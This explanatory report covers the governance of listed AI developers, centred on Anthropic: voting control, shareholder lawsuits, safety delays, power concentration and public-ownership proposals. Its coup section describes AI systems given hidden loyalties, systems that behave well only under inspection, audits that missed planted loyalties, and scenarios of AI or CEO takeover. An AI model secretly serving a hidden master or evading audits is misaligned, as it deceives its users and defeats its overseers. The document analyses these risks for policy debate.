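The 2024 estimates for Alphabet and Meta are approximate. At each company's 2026 meeting, the founders or other holders of high-vote shares cast about two-thirds of the votes. If they cast the same share in 2024 and all voted no, support among other shareholders was about three times the published figure.

On that basis, about half of the outside votes at Alphabet and Meta in 2024 favored a report that the founders didn't want. Management won easily because of the founders' votes, and the result would otherwise have been close. By 2026, support had fallen for Alphabet's most popular AI proposal, as it had for social and environmental proposals generally.

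None of these shareholder proposals asked a company to delay a model. A company could probably have kept such a proposal off the ballot, because the SEC lets companies exclude proposals about ordinary business. Shareholders can therefore ask for a report on a decision more easily than they can vote on it.

The largest index funds rarely support environmental and social shareholder proposals, a category that includes most proposals on AI. Vanguard supported none of about 400 such proposals at American companies in its 2024 season. BlackRock supported about 4% worldwide in the year to June 2024 and less than 2% the following year. BlackRock has said that many proposals are too prescriptive or ask for things companies already do, which is certainly true of some. But a fund manager that almost never votes yes can't put much pressure on a board.

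Fund managers can also talk to directors in private, but the SEC has made that riskier. In February 2025 its staff advised that an investor with more than 5% of a company might lose the right to use a short disclosure form if it made its support for directors depend on changes in company policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused their meetings with companies while they worked out what the guidance meant.

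Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December, barely a month after its own listing. Very large newcomers can qualify after 15 trading days. Funds that track the index will then have to buy the shares, whatever their managers think of the price or the governance. Anthropic's early investors and staff can sell up to 303 million shares from 15 December, a few days before the funds must own them. Savers who have never heard of Anthropic will own a little of it through their pensions, with no practical way to influence it.

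Companies can also exclude shareholder proposals more easily than before. They used to ask the SEC's staff whether they could leave a proposal off the ballot, and the staff's answer usually settled the matter. In November 2025 the SEC announced that its staff would stop answering most of these requests for the season ending in September 2026. A company only had to state that it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out, and an investor who disagreed had to go to court. Atkins had suggested a month earlier that Delaware law might not entitle shareholders to make non-binding proposals at all, which would eliminate most proposals. SpaceX's own rules make it nearly impossible for shareholders to propose anything without Musk's help.

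### The right to sue

Lawsuits matter more when shareholders can't change a company by voting. In a class action, one investor sues for everyone with the same complaint, which makes small losses worth pursuing. No lawyer would take a case for someone who lost $9 on each of 100 shares, but Anthropic sold more than a billion shares in its offering, and the same loss on all of them would be about $10 billion.

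In September 2025 the SEC dropped its long-standing resistance to companies that require shareholders to bring their claims separately, in private arbitration. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper, and defenders of the change argue that class actions mostly move money from one group of shareholders to another while enriching lawyers. They are partly right, since the company pays and its current shareholders own it. But court cases are also one of the few ways the public can see a company's internal documents, and the most revealing evidence about OpenAI's board came out in court. Arbitration would close off this source because it is usually confidential.

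Lawyers generally read a 2025 change to Delaware's corporate code as preventing companies incorporated there, including Anthropic, from forcing shareholders into arbitration. But in March 2025 Delaware also weakened shareholders' position by making deals with controlling shareholders harder to challenge and narrowing the internal records that investors can demand to see.

Texas law gives SpaceX's directors more ways to limit shareholder lawsuits. A listed Texas company can set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its shares, for investors who want to sue directors on the company's behalf. Tesla, Musk's other large listed company, adopted the 3% minimum in May 2025, within days of the law's passage. At SpaceX's offering price, 3% of the company was worth about $53 billion. Hardly any investor but Musk could meet such a requirement, and such a suit would most likely be about him. Texas companies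 can also require shareholders to give up jury trials.

### Does a listing make companies short-sighted?

Critics often complain that stock markets push managers to neglect long-term work to satisfy investors who watch each quarter's results. Researchers have tested this by comparing listed companies with private ones, but the comparison is difficult because companies that list tend to differ from other companies even before they do so.

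*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Shai Bernstein, 2015) studies innovative American companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003, some of which withdrew before selling any shares. Companies are more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index falls in the two months after they file. A fall in the whole market has little to do with how inventive a particular company is, so it works something like a coin toss in deciding which companies list. Bernstein then compared the patents the companies later obtained.

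The companies that listed produced about as many patents, but other inventors cited those patents about 40% less. Some of their best inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The companies used the money they raised to buy other firms and their patents. Listing therefore changed how they innovated, but it isn't clear that they became less innovative overall.

In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared the accounts of thousands of private American companies with those of listed companies of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested nearly 7% of their assets a year, compared with about 4% for the listed ones, and their investment responded several times as strongly when their opportunities improved. The gap appeared mainly in industries where share prices react sharply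 to news about earnings, which suggests that managers of listed companies were holding back investment to protect the share price.

Other researchers disagree. Naomi Feldman and her colleagues used tax returns in *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (2021) and found that listed companies invested more, especially in research. In *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017), Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu found that listed companies did more and better research in industries that rely on outside money. Frontier AI probably relies on outside money more than any industry before it. The companies in Asker and his colleagues' data were mostly small, so the results are a weak guide to a company with commitments of $895 billion.

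Founder control should weaken the effect further, because managers who can't lose their jobs have less to fear from a bad quarter. Bernstein's results point this way, since the decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is the chief executive and his sister chairs the board. But extra votes for founders wouldn't have stopped the inventors Bernstein studied from leaving.

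It isn't obvious which effect the public should want. If listing made a developer invest less in its next model, AI would advance more slowly, and people worried about its safety might welcome that. They should be much less happy if the developer kept investing in the next model but spent less on research into whether that model was safe. Safety research is the sort of spending that managers under pressure tend to cut, because it takes years and customers seldom notice it. None of these studies separated spending on new models from spending on safety research.

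### How pressure reaches founders who can't lose a vote

Changes in the share price affect employees directly. An Anthropic employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the offering price had about $890,000 at the November low and almost $1.5 million on 4 December. If the price fell and stayed low, the company would have to issue more shares or pay more cash to keep its researchers, who can easily get jobs with competitors. In 2023, when OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman and put a planned sale of employee shares at risk, most of the staff threatened to quit. But employees who can sell their shares can also better afford to resign on principle.

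The company may also need new money. Anthropic had $131.8 billion at the end of September, and the offering and private sale brought in about $117 billion more before fees. That is little more than a quarter of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Revenue may cover the rest. If it didn't and Anthropic needed to raise another $50 billion, it would have to sell about 680 million shares at the November low, compared with about 400 million at the price on 4 December. The founders would keep their 50.1% of the votes either way, but a low price would leave them, their staff and the charities they've promised to support worse off.

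So far there is no sign that investors have punished Anthropic for caution. On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, adding about $190 billion to the company's value.

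Anthropic's shares were already recovering from a fall that had started during a worldwide sell-off, so the rise doesn't show that investors like delays. Investors may also have thought that a six-week delay would cost little, or liked the essay announcing it, in which Amodei called for laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals too. A month of trading is far too short to show what investors would do if Anthropic fell behind.

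### How to test Amodei's promise

On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, according to Hindustan Times. He said the money from the listing would strengthen the company's resolve.

Anthropic's account of competition to investors is harder to reconcile with that. Wang and Soni reported that the company told them customers' spending follows its latest models and that a company must keep releasing new ones to stay at the frontier. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's September essay urging the industry to slow down. The two statements also differ in legal weight, because investors can sue over a false description of the business in the prospectus, but courts usually treat a general promise of good conduct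 as too vague to mislead anyone. The prospectus does give Amodei some protection if he wants to keep his word. Anthropic warned buyers in it that the company might delay models and lose revenue, so they would find it hard to sue if that happened.

The six-week delay is evidence in his favor. Amodei called it substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said it wasn't a response to any particular incident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 people into safety and security work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. But before it listed, the company had also paused for more than a month, so this delay doesn't show whether public shareholders have changed anything.

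In the essay, Amodei also calls for a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of 14 days. If safety requires 60 to 90 days, Anthropic is falling well short for as long as its rivals don't have to wait. That is consistent with his view that voluntary action isn't enough, but also with Anthropic bending to business pressure.

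A good test of the promise needs a decision that makes Anthropic give up something it can't easily recover, and a standard the company set beforehand. The next opportunity is in January. Amodei has said he'll extend the delay then if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety. Anthropic could publish now what would satisfy him. It has already let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, review internal data and interview staff, and it could let METR report whether Anthropic met the standard. If Anthropic fell short and kept waiting while OpenAI or Google released a stronger model and its own revenue growth slowed, that would be strong evidence that it takes the promise seriously. If it resumed training in January without saying what had improved, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had become safer or had just grown impatient.

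## Could control of AI companies give a few people control over society?

Control of an AI company gives its leaders power over staff, products and a great deal of money. Whether it could also give them power over everyone else depends mostly on how much work AI comes to do. The worry is about power concentration, a situation in which a small group makes decisions that bind everyone else, who can't check or remove it. The argument that AI could cause this has four steps:

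1. Rulers and executives have always needed many people to carry out their decisions, and those people could refuse.
2. If AI did those people's work, their refusal would no longer matter.
3. Whoever directed the AI would gain the power that those people lost.
4. With a big enough lead in AI, the people directing it could protect their position so well that nobody could reverse the change.

The argument is about future AI systems. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never improved again. She would still expect some companies to have a lot of influence, but within the historical range. Critics such as the AI Now Institute, in its report *Artificial Power*, see this lesser concentration of power in large technology firms as already the main problem.

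### The power to refuse

There is good historical evidence that rulers need cooperation. In March 1920, rebel troops took Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Officials refused to carry out his orders, workers across Germany went on strike, and he gave up within five days. But refusal doesn't always help the side that wants restraint. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most of the company's employees threatened to quit, and he was reinstated.

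Large projects need a lot of people. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's overview of the problem for 80,000 Hours, cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs about 1.5 million. Someone who could do the same work with AI would have to persuade hardly anyone that it was a good idea. Money would also turn into power faster. A billionaire who wants more workers today has to find willing people with the right skills, but a company can copy an AI system as often as its computing power allows.

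Everyone else would lose their bargaining power at the same time. A government can imprison workers but can't confiscate their ability to work, so it has some reason to keep them content. If machines did the economic and military work, a strike would not hurt the government.

This step is weaker than it looks, because a few remaining workers could have a great deal of leverage. If 5,000 technicians kept the data centres and power stations running, a strike by them would do more damage than a strike by a million office workers does now. The argument therefore holds only if AI and robots also take over most physical work, or if the remaining workers are few enough for a ruler to bribe or frighten.

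The claim that nobody could reverse the change also needs its own support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that concentration alone doesn't establish catastrophe or permanent loss of power, and that anyone who predicts either must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Hadshar offers some explanations. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator dies. Uprisings fail if the people rising up have no effective force, and a regime without foreign rivals faces no threat from outside.

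### How AI could help someone seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the fullest case that AI could give a few people control over society. They identified three risk factors, any of which could let a small group take over a state without the many supporters that past coups needed.

One risk is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a leader. Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, and many have sworn an oath to a constitution. AI systems that replaced them would do whatever their developers and buyers had trained them to do. If they were trained to obey one person, that person could cancel an election and still have a working army and civil service.

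Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against. An AI system might appear to serve its users while secretly advancing somebody else's interests. Since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on. Products have been designed to behave well only under inspection before. Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them, which came to light after researchers measured the cars on the road. *AI Integrity* (2026) cites Volkswagen, Theranos and Enron as reasons to worry about executives who answer to nobody, and argues that the temptation to plant hidden loyalties would be greatest when capabilities were advancing suddenly. In the first test of whether such loyalties can be detected, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), outside audits mostly missed loyalties that researchers had planted in small-scale models,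 but checks on the training data found them. The company holds that data, so an outside auditor would depend on its cooperation.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people might use systems far better at strategy, persuasion or breaking into computers than anything their opponents had. Developers already use models internally before releasing them, and Anthropic's cybersecurity model Mythos went to chosen organisations first. According to the forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, Mythos makes some coups more plausible because it reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. The post also describes the restricted release as a useful precedent, since it let important organisations strengthen their defences first. But restricting the release also gives the company and its chosen partners exclusive access.

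### Company leaders and heads of state

Company leaders would have the AI but no army, whereas heads of state would have an army but might need somebody else's AI.

| | Company leader | Head of state |
|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Controls training and gets the strongest systems first | Commands the armed forces, police and civil service |
| Main obstacle | No legal authority outside the company | Officials, courts and legislators can resist, and so can AI suppliers |
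| Loyal AI workforce | Could replace the company's own staff | Could replace soldiers and officials |
| Hidden loyalties | Could reach government through systems the company sells | Mostly unnecessary if the leader can demand open loyalty |
| Exclusive access | Could keep the best models inside the company | Could demand it by contract or compulsion |

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said the risk was largest in countries that were already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their leaders were at least halfway to full control. There is some evidence for this concern. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI has greatly reduced the money and labour needed for mass surveillance, though it didn't create authoritarian practices. Because secret police then need fewer informers, fewer people are in a position to refuse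 to help.

Davidson thought a company leader would find it much harder than a head of state to seize power through military AI. Armed forces have serious security practices and already look for foreign sabotage, and it might be technically impossible to make a sprawling military system secretly obey one AI. An AI developer may also obstruct a head of state who tries to seize power. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a supplier could refuse a government's demands and that a government with other suppliers could punish it for refusing, though nothing in the dispute suggests that anyone planned a coup.

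AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a scenario in which a chief executive gets past those obstacles. Fearing that the government will take his company away, he makes its AI secretly loyal to him. The government then merges all American AI development into one project to stay ahead of China, and his systems run the project. His company's AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces. Everyone ambitious relies on its advice, and it gives his allies slightly better advice than his rivals. He ends up deciding everything important without staging a coup, while the president and Congress keep their titles.

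The story is an illustration, and its creators list the conditions it requires. Developers must have learned to give AI the goals they intend but still be unable to check reliably what goals a system has. One company must have a commanding lead, and its chief executive must want power badly enough to take it. The first two conditions are in tension, as the creators admit. A chief executive who couldn't inspect his systems' goals would have to trust that they were loyal to him and weren't using him to take power for themselves.

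Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, raised this worry as early as 2017, when he warned Elon Musk by email against creating "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". OpenAI's founders said they chose its non-profit structure partly to avoid such a dictatorship.

### When nobody seizes power

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people could gradually lose influence over society without any sudden leap in AI and without anybody intending it. They argued that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence also supports the direct influence people have through voting and consumer choice. As AI became a cheaper substitute for people, each company or ministry would have ordinary reasons to use it, and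 those that held back would lose to competitors.

A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and satisfied. Political scientists have seen a milder version of this in some oil states, whose rulers can fund the government from exports instead of taxing the population. People might still vote, but between elections the government could ignore them more easily than it could ignore the companies funding it.

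*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the worst version, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford basic necessities. Because no single company or event causes the harm, making one model safer wouldn't prevent it. Most of the prevention would have to come later, from managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A process that takes decades gives people time to notice it, and a long plateau in AI would give them more time.

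Hadshar's view in the 80,000 Hours interview lies between this account and the coup. She still worries about military takeovers but expects wealth and public understanding to matter as well. In her example, the United States still holds elections, but parties choose candidates with the help of AI that favors the companies that built it. Most people have no jobs and vote for whoever offers the best state payments. A small group decides foreign policy and investment. Nobody revolts, because most people are getting richer and few can tell what is happening.

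### What ownership would change

Economic rights would do little to prevent a coup. If the public owned 90% of an AI company through non-voting shares, its chief executive could still misuse the company's AI systems. Voting rights could help, since a board that can dismiss a chief executive can also question what they are doing. But at Meta and SpaceX, the founders have enough votes to block their own dismissal. Even where shareholders could remove a leader, they would have to act before any hidden loyalties built into the systems took effect. Someone who bought the company afterwards would own systems that still served its former leader.

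Government ownership could make a coup by a head of state easier, because the leader would not have to negotiate for the AI with an independent supplier that could refuse. The company would legally belong to the public, but the risk would depend largely on who could give orders to its AI systems and whether courts and legislators could inspect them.

In the gradual account, economic rights matter more. People who lost their wages could live on dividends if they owned enough shares, but very few do. Individual investors who bought at Anthropic's listing got at most about 1.5% of the company. Wider ownership would give people an income, but it wouldn't make anyone need their work. The dividends would also last only as long as courts and governments protected them, and a state that didn't depend on its citizens would have less reason to do so.

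Spreading the votes among more shareholders might not slow the process either. Ordinary shareholders would face the same competitive pressure as founders, because a company that kept its workers might lose customers to one that used AI instead.

### Would rivals catch up?

The most obvious objection is that nobody has a large lead. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by months. If several groups have similar AI, each can resist the others.

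Davidson thinks that having even two developers rather than one would help a great deal. They could check each other's systems for hidden loyalties, and an army could use both, with one company's AI operating a robot and the other's able to shut it down. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. The market is concentrated, but three independent suppliers are much safer than one in this respect.

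A lead of a few months could still become decisive if AI took over AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead when it automates its research, and research then goes ten times as fast. By the time its rival automates too, the leader has made 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace. This is why a lead of only three to six months is enough in the AI Futures scenario. There, the leader's rivals inspect its AI, but by then their own systems are too weak to catch it.

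How much a lead matters therefore depends on whether automated research speeds up that much, which nobody knows. A shortage of chips, or experiments that can't go any faster, might limit the speedup, and then the companies behind would catch up.

An economic lead would also have to last a long time. Hadshar's overview discusses whether one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world until it held more than 99% of resources. A country that starts with a quarter of world output and grows 30% a year, while everyone else grows 3%, would need about 24 years to get there. If it doubled its output every year, it would need nearly nine years. During that time the others could copy its technology, refuse to trade with it, or go to war.

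Open-weight models alone don't solve the problem, because someone who downloads a model can run only as many copies as their chips allow. A giant company could run a thousand times as many AI workers as a small company using the same model. Few companies could match Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments for computing power.

### Would governments and slow adoption prevent it?

Governments have armies, courts and the power to tax. A chief executive who must obey government orders, as Amodei did when he disabled two models in June 2026, is far from controlling the country. The AI Futures team thinks a government that took the danger seriously could stop company leaders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be easier than stopping AI from developing harmful goals of its own.

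That is a strong reply to the fear that company leaders could take control, at least with current AI. It does not answer the same fear about heads of state, because they could abuse the power that restrains companies. Courts can restrain both, but they are slow. Anthropic's case against the Pentagon was still open after about eight months. A ruling after that long would come far too late to stop someone whose AI could complete a takeover in weeks.

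The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society slowly. Jotwell, where law professors review recent scholarship, explains their distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. Building a better language model is invention, using it to make a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Diffusion takes longest because organisations have to change how they work and be willing to trust the result. If armies and ministries take decades to rely on AI, other people will have time to notice a problem and respond.

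Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up better for institutions than for sales. Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly, but the Pentagon planned to replace Anthropic's models in all its classified work within about seven months. This suggests that the military didn't yet depend on them very deeply and hadn't ceded control to its supplier.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that they need not stay gradual. Slow adoption also protects people least from AI use within the AI companies, which can give AI as much of their own research as they like without waiting for cautious customers. The dangerous lead in the AI Futures scenario comes from handing research to AI in this way. War might also make governments less patient with testing.

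Narayanan and Kapoor include concentration of power, along with mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule, among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology. In a presentation, Narayanan told his audience to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt a sudden coup, but a much weaker reason to doubt the gradual account, which doesn't depend on rapid change.

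### How likely is it?

Both estimates in the table are guesses by people who study the danger, and they cover different events.

| Source | What it estimates | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, speaking to AXRP in August 2025 | An AI-enabled coup in the United States | About 10%, which he called "very made up" | Roughly two doubtful steps, at about 40% each |
| AI Futures Project | A chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself doesn't take over | 2% to 20% | The range of team members' guesses |

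Davidson thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop the strongest AI, and that their chief executives would face few effective checks and want more influence. As evidence, he claimed that Musk was altering Grok's instructions to promote his own politics. The Grok incidents may not have been deliberate, so they are weaker evidence than he suggested. He doubted that an executive would do something as extreme as planting hidden loyalties in an AI, or that it would work.

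Multiplying two 40% steps gives 16%, which he rounded down to about 10%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because it might have to cover both company leaders and presidents. If each had an independent 10% chance, the combined chance would be 19%.

Sceptics say that the scenario needs several failures at once, and that people forget how fast probabilities shrink when multiplied. The AI Futures scenario has four main requirements. If these were the only requirements, an overall probability of 2% would mean giving each one about a 38% chance, and 20% would mean about 67%. Moderate disagreement about each requirement can therefore produce a tenfold difference in the overall estimate.

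Multiplying the separate probabilities underestimates the combined risk when the failures have a common cause. Suppose that a big lead, weak oversight and undetected loyalties each have a 20% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8%. But a sudden jump in capability could cause all of them. If each failure after the first had a 60% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all three would be 7.2%.

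In the LessWrong discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a sceptic argued that advice slightly favoring a chief executive was unlikely to make him more than about ten times as likely to become dictator. Someone who started with a one in 100,000 chance would still have only a one in 10,000 chance. The sceptic later conceded that the imagined AI was far better at politics than they had assumed, which made the story more plausible. The disagreement was about how capable AI would become, and so are most disagreements about these estimates.

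### Would a few careful controllers be safer?

Some people who worry about AI would rather have few developers than many. If dangerous models spread widely, more people could use them to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. A single developer could also take more time over safety than developers in a race, who have reasons to skimp on it. In an overview, Hadshar acknowledges these advantages and adds that war between great powers would be impossible if one country held all the power.

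A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* gave a numerical example of a stronger version of this argument. If an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover only 10% of it, then making a human takeover more likely is worthwhile when the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%. This assumes that a human takeover would replace good and bad futures in proportion to their likelihood.

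Suppose a human takeover destroys a fraction *L* of the future's value, and a fraction *s* of the futures it replaces would otherwise have ended in an AI takeover. The exchange is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than *L*. Davidson put the chance of an AI takeover at about 10%, the same as for a coup. Of 100 futures, 10 have coups and AI takes over in 10 of the other 90, so *s* is about 11%. That barely exceeds the commenter's 10% for *L*. If a human takeover destroyed a fifth of the future's value, the exchange would not be worthwhile.

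A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* disputes the value of *s*. The commenter argues that someone attempting a coup must trust AI to carry it out and can't easily have people supervise the AI at the same time, so the attempt would make it easier for AI with harmful goals to take power. The commenter accepts that a successful coup would reduce the remaining danger, partly by ending the race within that country, but argues that in most cases nobody would have taken over without the coup.

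The value of *L* depends on who takes control, and a figure as low as 10% would require a remarkably good ruler, one who cared about everyone else, kept caring once nobody could object, and chose successors who did the same. Hadshar argues that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits. She also mentions the more hopeful possibility that someone would take power reluctantly, to stop a dangerous race. Careful founders are likely to rule better than people who stage coups, but several of them can pass control to untested heirs.

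The race could also become more dangerous if developers and governments believe that only one of them will end up in charge, because each would have more reason to take risks to avoid losing. Narayanan objects that many proposed defences against superintelligence require concentrated corporate and government power and make society less able to recover from mistakes.

The number of AI developers could be anywhere between one and thousands. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of letting someone misuse its AI catastrophically, and a 10% chance of having a leader who would abuse control over society. Suppose also that these chances are independent, and that one honest developer is enough to stop the others.

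| Number of developers | Chance that at least one allows catastrophic misuse | Chance that all have leaders who would abuse control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18.3% | One in 10 billion |

With these invented numbers, going from one developer to two lowers the danger of abuse by nine percentage points and raises the danger of misuse by two. Going from three to ten raises the danger of misuse by more than 12 points and barely lowers the danger of abuse. A few developers under strict rules do better than either extreme. Davidson also prefers several regulated projects to a single central one.

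The result depends on the developers staying independent and roughly equal. If one pulled far ahead, an honest rival might not be able to stop it. If a government merged the three developers to win a race with another country, as happens in the AI Futures scenario, they would no longer be independent.

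## What would give the public a share or a say?

Most proposals would give the public either some of the money AI companies make or some power over what they do, but not both. A dividend wouldn't let the public stop a chief executive from misusing AI, and someone who lost their job to AI would get no income from a public veto. Judging a proposal therefore requires asking both who would receive the returns and who could stop a decision.

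### What savers already own

Anyone with a pension or an index fund may already own a little of the listed developers. The Federal Reserve's 2022 *Survey of Consumer Finances* found that 58% of American families owned shares, directly or through funds, and that their median holding was $52,000. But the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of household-owned shares, and the poorer half own about 1%.

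If a fund keeps 1% of its money in Anthropic and Anthropic's value doubles, a family with $52,000 in the fund gains $520, a family with $5 million gains $50,000, and the 42% of families without shares gain nothing. At a payout of 5% a year, someone who lost a $50,000 salary to AI would need $1 million of shares to replace it, about 19 times the median holding of $52,000.

Savers have little say either. BlackRock and Vanguard let savers in some funds choose a voting policy, but the founders of Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic would outvote them.

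Elon Musk has promised to give one SpaceX share to every child in America next year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The United States has about 73 million children, so the gift would be worth about $10 billion at the $135 offering price, or a little over half a percent of the company. It would reach families who own no shares, but each child's share would be worth $135.

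### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues proposed a larger transfer in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would sign a contract promising to give away part of its profits if they became enormous compared with the world economy. The percentage would rise with profits. The table applies an illustrative schedule from the paper to a company that earns $2 trillion in a year when world output is $120 trillion.

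| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | In dollars | Portion owed | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | Next $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | Remaining $800 billion | 20% | $160 billion |
| Above 10% | None | 50% | $0 |

The company would owe about $171 billion, or $21 for each person on Earth. Today's companies would owe far less. Alphabet, for example, earned about $132 billion in 2025 and would have owed about $120 million.

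The idea depends on companies signing early. A company that doesn't know whether it will ever earn such profits gives up little by signing, and it may gain goodwill from staff and governments. Once the profits arrive, keeping the promise costs a great deal, and the company is rich enough to fight it in court. OpenAI made a similar promise when it capped investors' returns, but it negotiated the cap away in 2025, before any investor had reached it.

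Profit is also a poor trigger for a windfall clause when a company spends everything it earns on growth. Anthropic reached a valuation of more than $1 trillion while reporting a loss. No frontier developer is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. If one did, the beneficiaries could sue for their money but couldn't block the release of a model.

### A national fund

A public wealth fund would hold shares in AI companies for everyone, without waiting for the companies to make profits. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026). At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake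 would be worth $42.5 billion, or $125 per American.

President Trump has also shown interest in a public stake, but in June there was no legal mechanism for transferring one, according to Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into "Trump accounts", investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

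Senator Bernie Sanders went much further that month. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require any company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to pay a one-time tax, in stock, equal to half its equity. Sanders estimates the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. A 5% annual dividend would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per American.

The $7 trillion figure implies that the companies it covers are worth about $14 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX together were worth less than $4 trillion that summer, so most of the value would have to come from much larger companies such as Alphabet or Microsoft. Sanders told AP that the public wouldn't lose money even if the AI bubble burst. Taxpayers wouldn't have paid for the shares, but if the shares lost half their value, the dividend would fall to about $500, which would hurt people who had come to rely on it.

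The $200 million threshold might also protect the largest companies from new competitors. A start-up that expected to cross it would be worth about half as much to investors, and would find it harder to raise money than an incumbent that had already paid.

Sanders also wants to give the public a say through a commission of seven people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, that would use the fund's voting shares to block harmful decisions. But half of a company's equity doesn't automatically bring half of its votes. If Anthropic gave the fund as many new one-vote shares as it has existing shares, the commission would have about 64% of Class A but only about 32% of the general votes, because the founders' special share would still carry 50.1%. At SpaceX, Musk would keep about 70% of the votes if all the shares he now votes carry ten votes each. To change that, the law would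 have to override the companies' charters. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*, published before Sanders introduced the bill, said it would give the government equal representation on each board, which would solve much of the problem.

Bernie Sanders's bill for 50% public ownership of American AI companies has almost no chance of passing Congress, according to TAG24. Sanders cites Norway's oil fund as a model, but that fund may not own more than 10% of any listed company. It is worth $2.3 trillion and helps pay for public services. Alaska's oil fund pays most residents between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. Both funds distribute wealth without trying to run the oil companies.

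### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has already set aside shares for its fund, which it announced on 18 October 2026. Lichtenberg reported eight days later that the fund had received 846.8 million Class N shares, which have no vote. The table shows their value divided equally among 8.2 billion people and among 340 million Americans.

| Anthropic's share price | Value of the fund | Per person on Earth | Per American |
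|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (November low) | $63 billion | $8 | $184 |
| $83 (offering price) | $70 billion | $9 | $207 |
| $124.08 (4 December high) | $105 billion | $13 | $309 |

These are one-time amounts. If the fund paid out 5% a year at the offering price, each American would get about $10 annually. If Anthropic instead gave the whole fund to workers who had lost their jobs to AI, a million workers could receive $70,000 each, or ten million could receive $7,000 each. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists possible uses including donations to non-profits, payments to specific groups and help for workers affected by AI.

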